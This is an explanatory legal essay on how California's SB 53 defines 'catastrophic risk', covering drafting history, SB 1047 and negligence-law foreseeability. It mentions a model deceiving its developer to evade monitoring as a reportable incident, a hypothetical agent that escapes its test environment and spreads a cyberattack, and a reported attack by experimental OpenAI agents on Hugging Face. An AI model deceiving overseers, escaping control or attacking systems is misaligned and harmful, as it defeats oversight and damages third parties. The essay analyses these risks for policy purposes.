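# "Foreseeable and material risk": how California's SB 53 defines catastrophic AI risk

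## What SB 53 says and whom it binds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, requires companies that train very large AI models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first US state to enact a statute specifically about the safety and transparency of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day.

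Most of the law's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The Legislature set no threshold for how likely the incident has to be and did not define "foreseeable" or "material", so what a developer has to assess and disclose depends heavily on how one reads those words.

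In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Wiener, and then convened a working group. SB 53 is meant to carry out the recommendations in the group's final report, published in June 2025. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get powers to check their claims. The law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

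### Coverage, duties and penalties

SB 53 binds "frontier developers" and places extra duties on the large ones. A frontier developer is a person (in practice, a company) who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

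Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold missed the models the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into breaking their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also put riskier models below the threshold.

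The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains these main duties:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large one must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
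- A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
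- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
- No frontier developer may silence or punish safety staff who disclose a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and a large one must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

Summaries of the law sometimes confuse which duties apply to which developers. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for instance, states that all frontier developers must provide an internal reporting channel, but the statute requires this only of large ones.

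SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is loss of control over a model, if the loss causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second and fourth kinds therefore depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

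Only the state Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature cut that ceiling from $10 million while amending the bill. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full statute, applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but owes nothing under that clause. Private citizens cannot sue over these failures, though employees can sue over retaliation.

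SB 53 leaves other laws in place, and the Attorney General has used them. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta later sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

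### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. It consists of one long sentence and a list of exclusions.

Under SB 53's definition, a catastrophic risk must be "a foreseeable and material risk", so it has to be both foreseeable and material. The definition does not require actual harm, so a catastrophic risk can exist even if nothing ever goes wrong.

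The risk must arise from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The other three words cover the time before release, so a model that has never left the company's servers can pose a catastrophic risk. For example, an experiment during training could go wrong, or thieves could copy carelessly stored weights.

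The risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. The word "will" is part of the description of the outcome at risk, so the harm need not be certain. A forecaster can likewise announce a 10 percent risk that it will rain without predicting rain. "Materially contribute" means that the developer's activity must play a real part in causing the harm, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. The definition thus uses "material" to describe the risk and "materially" to describe the size of the developer's part in the harm.

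The harm must pass one of two thresholds: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The statute does not define "serious injury", but it defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which covers more than buildings and machines. A separate section, 22757.16, excludes a fall in the value of equity from property damage. If an AI-run attack cut a company's market value by $5 billion and destroyed $300 million worth of equipment, only the $300 million would count.

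All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", so a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would not meet the threshold, even though they total $2 billion. The statute does not specify where one incident ends and another begins. One piece of malicious code that spreads through thousands of companies looks like a single incident, but a month-long campaign against many targets is harder to classify.

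The incident must also involve a frontier model that does at least one of three things:

- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

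The list's cyberattack item applies only where no human meaningfully supervises the model, and the Legislature did not specify whose supervision matters. Read literally, the item excludes an attack on a power grid if a criminal directs the model at every step, however many people the attack hurts. The weapons item has no such condition, so it can apply even when a person directs the model.

The definition has three exclusions. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which largely repeats the causation test in the definition's main sentence. Under the statute,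 catastrophic risk "does not include a foreseeable and material risk from" these sources, so a risk can be both foreseeable and material and still fall outside the definition.

Let *H* be the event that a developer's activity materially contributes to harm above one of the numerical thresholds, in a single incident, through one of the listed kinds of conduct, with no exclusion applying. Each part of *H* describes an outcome, and any outcome specified in enough detail either meets that part or doesn't, though some cases are open to argument. Whether a part is met doesn't depend on *P(H)*, the probability that *H* will happen. Probability can matter only through the words in the definition that *H* leaves out, which are "foreseeable and material".

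The Legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". The chapter defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "model weight", but neither of these adjectives. "Material" and "materially" also appear in the rules on changes to a framework and on false statements, again without a definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law requires no such review of the definition of catastrophic risk. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which may favor a broad reading of "foreseeable and material", but this direction does not set a probability threshold.

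The Labor Code contains a second version of the definition for the whistleblower rules, with the same "foreseeable and material risk" qualifier. This version refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models", so it also covers a frontier developer's models that fall below the computing threshold.

### One scenario, run through the definition

Suppose an invented company, Tamarack, had $2 billion in revenue last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to let the model work unsupervised overnight as an autonomous agent on internal programming tasks. Its safety team writes down one possible outcome that worries them. The agent breaks out of its test environment, finds an unknown flaw in a widely used accounting program, and spreads through it to thousands of businesses, where it destroys records and equipment worth $1.6 billion. Those businesses also lose $4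 billion in market value, but nobody is hurt.

| Element | Tamarack's scenario | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer and frontier model | The training run used more than 10^26 operations | Yes |
| Development, storage, use or deployment | Internal use; the law does not require a release | Yes |
| Material contribution | The agent found the flaw and carried out the attack | Yes |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | No casualties, but $1.6 billion in lost records and equipment; the $4 billion fall in share prices does not count | Yes |
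| Single incident | One escape and one flaw, with a continuous spread | Very probably |
| Listed conduct | A cyberattack that no human supervised, and also an escape from the developer's control | Yes |
| Exclusions | The damage comes from the agent's actions and not from public information; the federal government has no part in it; the accounting program had a flaw, but the agent's own part was material | None applies |
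| Foreseeable and material risk | The answer depends on what the adjectives mean and on the facts about the risk, including how likely the outcome is | Open |

If the lost records and equipment were worth only $600 million, the scenario would fall short of the damage threshold, because the fall in share prices would not count toward it. If an engineer supervised the agent closely and could stop it at any point, the cyberattack item would not apply, and the scenario would qualify only if the agent had evaded control.

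A change in probability affects only the last row. If one member of the safety team puts the chance of this outcome at 1 in 20 over the coming year and a colleague puts it at 1 in 50,000, they can agree on every other row and still disagree about whether Tamarack faces a catastrophic risk. Compromising on 1 in 1,000 would not settle the question, because the statute sets no numerical threshold for probability.

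## From defining a harm to defining a risk

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered much the same disasters as SB 53, but it defined only the disaster and stated separately in each duty how likely that disaster had to be. SB 53 includes the likelihood test in its definition of "catastrophic risk," so "foreseeable and material" applies wherever that term appears.

### Where each bill put the probability

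SB 1047's term was "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, contains the definition as the committee then proposed to amend it. It covered four kinds of harm that a "covered model" (broadly, one that took more than $100 million of computing power to train) might cause or enable:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
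- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- harm on the same scale from a model that autonomously does something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

A separate rule, not the list, addressed probability. It barred a developer from using or releasing a model commercially or publicly if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm". The final text of *SB 1047* changed the end of the phrase to "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The same test applied to the safety protocol that each developer had to write. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the protocol had to specify how the developer would protect against "unreasonable risk of causing or materially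 enabling a critical harm".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activity "will materially contribute to" the deaths, injuries or damage.

SB 1047 defines what counts as a critical harm, and the probability of that harm matters only when a duty depends on it, for instance on whether the risk of the harm is unreasonable. SB 53's definition starts from the event described in the previous section but covers it only if the risk of that event is foreseeable and material.

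SB 1047 defined a critical harm, but its duties applied before anyone was hurt. Under the June text, a developer had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm before releasing it, and could not release it if the risk was "unreasonable". The developer also had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" within 72 hours. Each duty had its own standard, so a legislator who thought one was too strict could have loosened it without changing the others.

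SB 53's design is tidier because everyone argues about one phrase, but any doubt about that phrase affects every duty that uses it. The design also layers some terms oddly. The September 2025 text required large developers to describe how they deal with "the potential for catastrophic risks", which expands to the potential for a foreseeable and material risk of *H*. A potential for a risk presumably covers more than the risk alone, but how much more is unclear.

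SB 53 defines the harm more precisely than SB 1047 did, with a specific number of people and a closed list of conduct. The June text of SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties" and ended with a catch-all for comparable harms.

### How the phrase passed through the drafts

Before the June amendments, SB 1047 switched between the terms "critical harm" and "hazardous capability", and defined the harm only by reference to the capability. A hazardous capability was a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the bill in terms of critical harms to simplify the language. It also narrowed the "significantly more difficult" condition, reasoning that the bill might otherwise not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because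 its maker could have used a knife just as easily.

SB 53 defined a risk from the start. The bill already used the words "foreseeable and material" on 27 March 2025, when it was about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster and did not yet include frontier AI frameworks or transparency reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 8 April, gives the bill's definition of "critical risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that building, storing or releasing a foundation model "will result in" more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed such a risk could report it to the authorities without retaliation.

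Defining a risk suits a whistleblower law because an engineer who spots a danger needs protection while there is still time to act. A law that protected only reports of completed disasters would be close to useless. The Senate committee similarly warned that without protected channels, companies might face fewer checks on irresponsible development "until after harm has occurred". The committee did not say that this was why the drafters chose the word "risk", but the bill's whistleblower origin is a plausible explanation. When the bill grew into a transparency law that summer, the drafters kept the phrase and built the new duties around it.

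All four versions in the table below kept "foreseeable and material" and the figure of $1 billion, while nearly everything around them moved.

| Version | Defined term | Developer's part in the harm | People killed or seriously injured | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Critical risk | "will result in" | More than 100 | Through a weapon, a cyberattack, criminal conduct by a model with limited human intervention, or a model's escape from control |
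| 8 July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | "will materially contribute to" | More than 100 | From a single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability" |
| July committee amendments | Catastrophic risk | "will materially contribute to" | More than 50 | As on 8 July, with changes to the list of crimes |
| 5 September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | "will materially contribute to" | More than 50 | From a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things |

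*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, covers both the 8 July text and the later amendments. The change from "will result in" to "will materially contribute to" loosened the causal test, because a developer can contribute to a disaster that somebody else causes. It also added a second use of "material" to the definition. The final version of SB 1047 had included a similar change, from "enable" to "materially enable".

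The committee's amendments lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The analysis gives no reason for the change, and the new number appears only in the marked-up text of the bill.

The July drafts also defined "dangerous capability" as "the capacity of a foundation model" to do any of four things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", commit certain crimes with limited human intervention, or evade control. The definition had no qualifier like "foreseeable" or "material", so it covered any model that could do one of these things, however remote the chance of harm. If tests had shown a model helping a hacker break into a practice network, that would have counted as a dangerous capability even if its developer put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at one in a million. Under the committee's amendments, large developers would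 have had to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks.

The September text removed that second route. In a later analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as "collapsing" the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk. The four capacities became three kinds of conduct, and the model now had to be "doing" one of them in the incident. Large developers must still describe their capability thresholds, but only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". So a company needs some view of what counts as a foreseeable and material risk before it knows which capabilities the law requires it to measure.

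The committee wrote that the September changes were meant to address opposition concerns, and several closely match objections from July. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that "single incident" was inconsistent with "scheme, or course of conduct". The September text kept only "single incident". The coalition had also objected that ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", and the new text covered only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The coalition had asked for exclusions for publicly available data and for contributions that were not material, and the September text included versions of both.

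The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, had made a different complaint, that the definition was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The drafters left "foreseeable and material" unchanged in the signed act, and New York later adopted California's wording.

### What the committees wrote about the adjectives

The three SB 53 analyses described above, from the Senate Judiciary Committee in April and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July and September, restate the definition without explaining what "foreseeable" or "material" means. The opening summary of the September analysis leaves out both words and describes catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

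The Assembly committee came closest to discussing foreseeability when it asked, in both analyses, whether there is "an evidentiary basis to believe that such harms could occur". It answered by citing a recommendation from Newsom's working group that policymakers focus on marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines). It then argued that the listed conduct meets this test because each item used to require expert knowledge. This explains the choice of conduct, but it doesn't establish how good the evidence must be, or how likely the harm, before a risk of such conduct counts.

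The words "foreseeable" and "material" appear in a few other places in the legislative record. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Wiener on protecting people from "the known and foreseeable risks that advanced AI systems present", which suggests he thought a risk could be foreseeable without already being known. The findings in the July text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced them, use each word once. One finding calls for balancing the technology's "benefits and material risks", and another sets an expectation that developers take due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

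The committee's July amendments set higher penalty tiers for violations that create "a material risk of death, serious physical injury, or a catastrophic risk". The committee's plain-language summary of those tiers replaced "material risk" with "danger". A court might take this as weak evidence that the drafters meant "material" in an everyday sense, something like "real" rather than "theoretical". But the Legislature later dropped the tiers, the substitution may have been careless, and "danger" doesn't specify a threshold either.

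Another July provision, also later removed, referred to models that do not pose "material catastrophic risks". The word "material" was redundant there, because the definition of catastrophic risk already required the risk to be material.

People outside the Legislature interpreted "material risk" in different ways. In its letter opposing the bill, the Chamber of Progress put "materially likely" in quotation marks as though the phrase came from the definition, which does not contain it. The association had apparently read "material risk" as a statement about likelihood, and it objected that nobody could tell how likely a harm had to be to qualify.

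Anthropic, which supported the bill, paraphrased catastrophic risks in its September letter as "risks that could foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident" or to large monetary damage. This turns "foreseeable" and "material" into adverbs that describe the contribution rather than the risk. Under that wording, a one-in-a-million scenario could qualify if the model's contribution to it was large and foreseeable. Neither letter was written as an interpretation of the statute, and it would be unfair to hold Anthropic to a one-line summary. Still, an opponent of the bill read the same words as a test of likelihood, whereas Anthropic's paraphrase makes them a test of causation.

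### "Unreasonable" and "material"

An unreasonable risk is one that somebody should not have run. In negligence law, deciding that usually means comparing the risk with what it would have cost to avoid it, and with the good that the risky activity does. If avoiding a risk costs *B*, the harm would come to *L*, and its probability is *P*, then a person who declines to take the precaution acts unreasonably when

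*B* < *P* × *L*

Take Tamarack, the invented company from the previous section, whose agent might escape and destroy $1.6 billion worth of records and equipment. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 1 in 1,000 over the coming year. The expected harm is then 0.001 × $1.6 billion, or $1.6 million. If a $200,000 monitoring system would remove the danger, it is unreasonable to go without it. If the only remedy is to abandon a project worth $90 million, then on this arithmetic Tamarack may reasonably carry on. (Real cases rarely come with such neat figures, and a court might refuse to treat a mass-casualty risk this way at all.)

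The probability and size of the loss are the same in both versions of the story. Only the cost of the precaution differs, and that changes whether the risk is unreasonable. Whether a risk is "material" does not clearly depend on that cost. In ordinary use, the word describes how much a risk matters, and a risk does not matter less because it would be expensive to remove. The July finding about balancing benefits against "material risks" fits this reading, since the drafters seem to have assumed that a risk is already material before it is balanced against benefits.

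SB 1047 needed a word that allowed risks to be weighed against benefits, because it would have stopped companies from releasing models. A flat ban on releasing any model with a material risk of critical harm could have blocked models whose benefits far exceeded their dangers. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that a later version of the bill required "reasonable care, the default standard in common law", and did not require developers to prevent every harm. Under that standard, a company could concede that its model carried some risk of critical harm and argue that it had taken reasonable care.

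SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it found, but does not stop it from releasing a model because of those risks. If the statute defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and *unreasonable* risk, a developer that found a serious danger but concluded that the benefits of release outweighed it could say that the risk was reasonable and therefore not catastrophic. The public would then hear least about the dangers that companies had knowingly decided to accept. Because the statute uses "material" instead, a company can still decide that a risk is worth running, but that decision does not by itself take the risk out of the definition.

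This argument does not appear in the committee analyses, and there is no sign that the drafters of the March bill had it in mind when they wrote about whistleblowers. It is also limited because the statute does not define "material," so a developer could still weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether a risk is material.

"Unreasonable" was also imprecise, but one version of SB 1047 proposed a body that could have interpreted it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists, among the tasks of a proposed Frontier Model Division, issuing guidance and standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks from covered models with hazardous capabilities". Such guidance could have included worked cases or numbers. SB 53 created no equivalent body to interpret "material".

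### Acting before the evidence is in

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its stated case for acting early on the "evidence dilemma". Its July analysis opens by quoting the *International AI Safety Report*, the source of the term and a review by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

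The committee applied this mainly to what it called the more speculative risks, such as widespread harm from malicious users or a loss of human control over AI. Deepfakes and privacy violations have already happened, so a legislature can study the damage and respond, but there is no record of an engineered pandemic to study. Newsom had already written in his veto message that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but also that he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

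A disclosure law is a fairly inexpensive response to the dilemma. If a feared risk is imaginary, the developer has spent money on tests and documents, and the public has learned that the tests found little. If the risk is real, outsiders may hear about it in time to respond. Either way, the state gains evidence. Secure AI Project and other supporters made this point in July when they described these dangers as ones the bill "aims to address and gather more evidence about".

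For this to work, the duties have to apply to risks. The committee used two examples from the working group's report to show why. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Energy companies' internal simulations predicted several kinds of future harm while the consequences were still, in the working group's word, "speculative". In both industries, the companies had the useful information long before the full damage was visible to outsiders, so a duty to disclose harms would have revealed it decades too late.

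The comparison is imperfect because AI developers have less evidence to work from. A cigarette maker could count cancers among smokers, and oil companies were modeling a physical process that outside scientists could check. An AI developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe has no earlier catastrophes of the same kind to count, and its test results concern a model it may replace within months, so its disclosures will often contain informed guesses.

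The definition raises the same dilemma. If "foreseeable and material" covers a danger that experts take seriously on partial evidence, the law applies early, as the committee intended. If it covers only well-documented risks, developers can wait for the evidence that the law was supposed to bring out. The committee's reasoning and the instruction to construe the act liberally both favor the first reading. But the committee never tied its discussion of evidence to those two adjectives, and a developer's lawyer could argue that the Legislature must have added them to exclude some risks.

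### The case for naming a harm

One argument for SB 1047's term, "harm," is that a harm is much easier to check than a risk. After an attack, hospitals and coroners can count the victims, and insurers and accountants can estimate the damage. People will still dispute whether the model caused the harm, but its effects can be observed. A claim that a model posed a 1-in-1,000 risk last year is far harder to test, because a year without a catastrophe is the likely outcome whether the estimate was right, ten times too high, or ten times too low.

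A definition of harm matters most for liability. To award damages, a court needs an injury, a cause and an amount, and the definition identifies at least the kind of injury to look for. The June 2024 text of SB 1047, for example, allowed damages and court-ordered shutdowns only where harm had already occurred or the public was in imminent danger. The Attorney General could also seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. A company facing penalties that large would want to know exactly what the law required of it.

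The Chamber of Progress made the same objection to SB 53, warning that companies might face liability or investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the whistleblower rules, which by then required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The trade groups argued that these terms were inherently subjective. They wrote that people in research and development may disagree a good deal about which actions constitute risk, so employees and companies need a bright line.

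An earlier draft of SB 1047 partly supports this worry. It exempted developers who could certify, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", since a developer could not test a model without training it and could not train it without the certification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that requiring an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing, and removed the exemption. SB 53 avoids this problem because it does not make training depend on a certificate, but it still requires people to judge events that have not occurred.

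The point about verification is a weaker argument for SB 1047's design than it seems, though, because the bill's central prohibition depended on whether there was an unreasonable *risk* of critical harm. An unreasonable risk is no easier to verify after the fact than a material one. Defining the harm separately clarified what developers had to prevent, but it did not make the probability easier to establish. A harm definition has its full benefit for verification only when the duty applies only after harm occurs, and a law made up of such duties would leave the public uninformed until the first disaster.

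A legislature can use different triggers for different duties. In September, the SB 53 drafters narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause death or bodily injury, but the duties to assess and disclose still depended on risk. The drafters could also have kept a plain definition of the harm and written a separate probability standard into each disclosure duty, as SB 1047 did. That would have let them set a low bar for what a company must assess and a higher one for what it must report urgently, but it would also have given them several undefined standards to explain instead of one.

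## When a catastrophe counts as foreseeable

No court appears to have ruled on what "foreseeable" means in SB 53. The closest litigation concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging that law on First Amendment grounds, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could have much wider effects. At an early stage of the case, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*, the judge rejected the complaint that the statute doesn't define words such as "dataset", noting that the company "seems to understand and use with ease" that word. A judge might answer a complaint about "foreseeable" in the same way, but that word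 is harder to apply because people disagree about whether an event was foreseeable far more often than about whether something is a dataset.

The best available guide to the meaning of "foreseeable" is California negligence law, in which judges have interpreted the word for decades. It is only an analogy, because a court decides after an accident whether somebody must pay for it, whereas a developer under SB 53 must decide beforehand whether it has to assess and disclose a risk. Still, courts often presume that a legislature using an established legal term intended its established meaning, and the act's findings use the negligence term "due care".

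### What a reasonable developer would foresee

In 1974, Charles Bigbee was in a phone booth in Inglewood, California, when a drunk driver veered off the road toward him. He saw the car coming but, by his account, the door jammed and trapped him inside. The phone company and its co-defendants argued that nobody could have foreseen the crash, and a trial judge agreed. The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment in *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983). The booth stood 15 feet from a major road, and another car had hit a booth in the same place 20 months earlier, so a jury could reasonably find that the risk was foreseeable.

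The justices wrote that foreseeability "is not to be measured by what is more probable than not". An event can be foreseeable if it is likely enough that a sensible person would consider it when deciding how to act. A catastrophe with a 2 percent chance could easily qualify. By contrast, New York's RAISE bill at one stage required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum described as a narrower standard. SB 53 contains no such phrase, so a developer cannot show that a catastrophe is unforeseeable just by showing that it is improbable.

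Under *Bigbee*, foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless does not settle whether a catastrophe was foreseeable. The developer's actual knowledge still matters, because a reasonable company with alarming test results would act on them.

One judge, Kroninger, dissented in part. He argued that the defendants had no duty to protect callers from stray cars, particularly because nothing suggested that they were in "a superior position to foresee the risk of harm". A frontier developer usually is in such a position, because it knows how it trained the model and can test it before anyone else has access. Kroninger also quoted an earlier ruling that "virtually every act involves some conceivable danger". In negligence law, courts deal with that problem by weighing the danger against the usefulness of the conduct.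 SB 53 relies largely on the word "material" to exclude dangers that are conceivable but too slight to matter.

### The date on which knowledge counts

Negligence courts look at what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury. Otherwise, every disaster that happened would count as foreseeable. The court in *Bigbee* did not state this as a rule, but all the evidence it relied on, such as the earlier crash, predated the accident.

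Under SB 53 there may be no injury, so the natural date for judging foreseeability is the date each duty falls due, such as the day a developer publishes a transparency report or completes the yearly review of its framework. Suppose Tamarack, the invented company from the earlier sections, releases a model and its transparency report in March, when neither its own careful tests nor any published research suggests that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. In May a university group publishes a method for getting such help from models. The May discovery does not make the March report wrong, but Tamarack would have to consider it in its next review. If a reasonable developer would have been following such research, it would be no excuse that nobody on Tamarack's safety team had read the paper.

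### How specific the foreseen event must be

The more detail a description of a disaster includes, the less foreseeable the disaster seems, so a defendant has reason to prefer a detailed description. California judges have often refused to accept one. In *Bigbee*, the justices required only that "the general character of the event or harm" be foreseeable. They gave the example of being hit by a car while standing in a phone booth, without mentioning the driver, the hour or the jammed door.

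The Supreme Court of California applied a similar approach to a fatal crash in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011). A driver for the grocery company Ralphs had stopped his truck beside an interstate highway to eat a snack, in an area marked for emergency parking only. Adelelmo Cabral left the road at high speed, hit the back of the truck and died. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on Cabral and 10 percent on the truck driver. Ralphs argued that it owed Cabral no duty of care because nothing about that spot made an accident likely. The court instead asked whether it is generally foreseeable that an out-of-control vehicle will hit one parked beside a freeway, and found that it clearly is. Whether the truck stood 6, 16 or 26 feet from traffic was not critical to that question. The court also cited an earlier decision rejecting an "ultra-specific" description of a risk, which had included how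 many feet the victim was standing from the line at the edge of the road.

In *Cabral*, the Supreme Court of California described the event broadly because it was deciding whether a duty of care exists for a whole category of conduct, which is a question for a judge. A jury then decides whether a particular defendant was careless, and it can consider the details. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, separates the two questions more sharply. The court cited its comment that whether a risk is foreseeable turns on the particular facts, so there is little use in judging foreseeability for a whole class of cases at once. The Restatement would therefore keep foreseeability out of the judge's decision about duty and leave it to juries, unless no reasonable person could disagree. California judges still treat foreseeability as a major factor in deciding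 whether a duty exists.

A developer might cite the Restatement to argue that SB 53 requires a specific inquiry, since the definition concerns the risk from a particular developer's work with a frontier model. It seems right that the evidence should be specific, but it doesn't follow that the description of the event must be too. In *Bigbee* the justices described the accident in general terms, then used specific facts about the booth and the road to decide whether a jury could call it foreseeable. One can likewise describe a catastrophe in general terms and use specific facts about a model to decide whether it was foreseeable.

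Suppose Tamarack trains a new model with strong knowledge of biology, and a member of the safety team worries that somebody could use it to start an epidemic. The team could describe that event at three levels of detail.

| Description | Is it foreseeable? | What the description does |
|---|---|---|
| "A mass-casualty attack" | Yes, for every developer | It leaves out the model, so it gives the same answer for a harmless one |
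| "A biological attack aided by a model" | Yes as a kind of event; for Tamarack, it depends on what the model can do and who can use it | It gives different answers for models with different abilities |
| "This pathogen by this route" | Usually no, unless tests or research have pointed to that pathogen and route | It makes nearly every attack unforeseeable until somebody carries it out |

"A biological attack aided by a model" fits the statute best, because it closely follows the definition's item on "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. With this description, "foreseeable" can exclude some risks, whereas it would exclude nothing with the vaguest description and almost everything the Legislature was worried about with the most detailed one. If Tamarack's model offers less virology than a good textbook, such an attack may not be a foreseeable result of releasing it, even though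 people have warned about AI-aided attacks in general. If the model can correct a specialist's mistakes, the attack probably is foreseeable.

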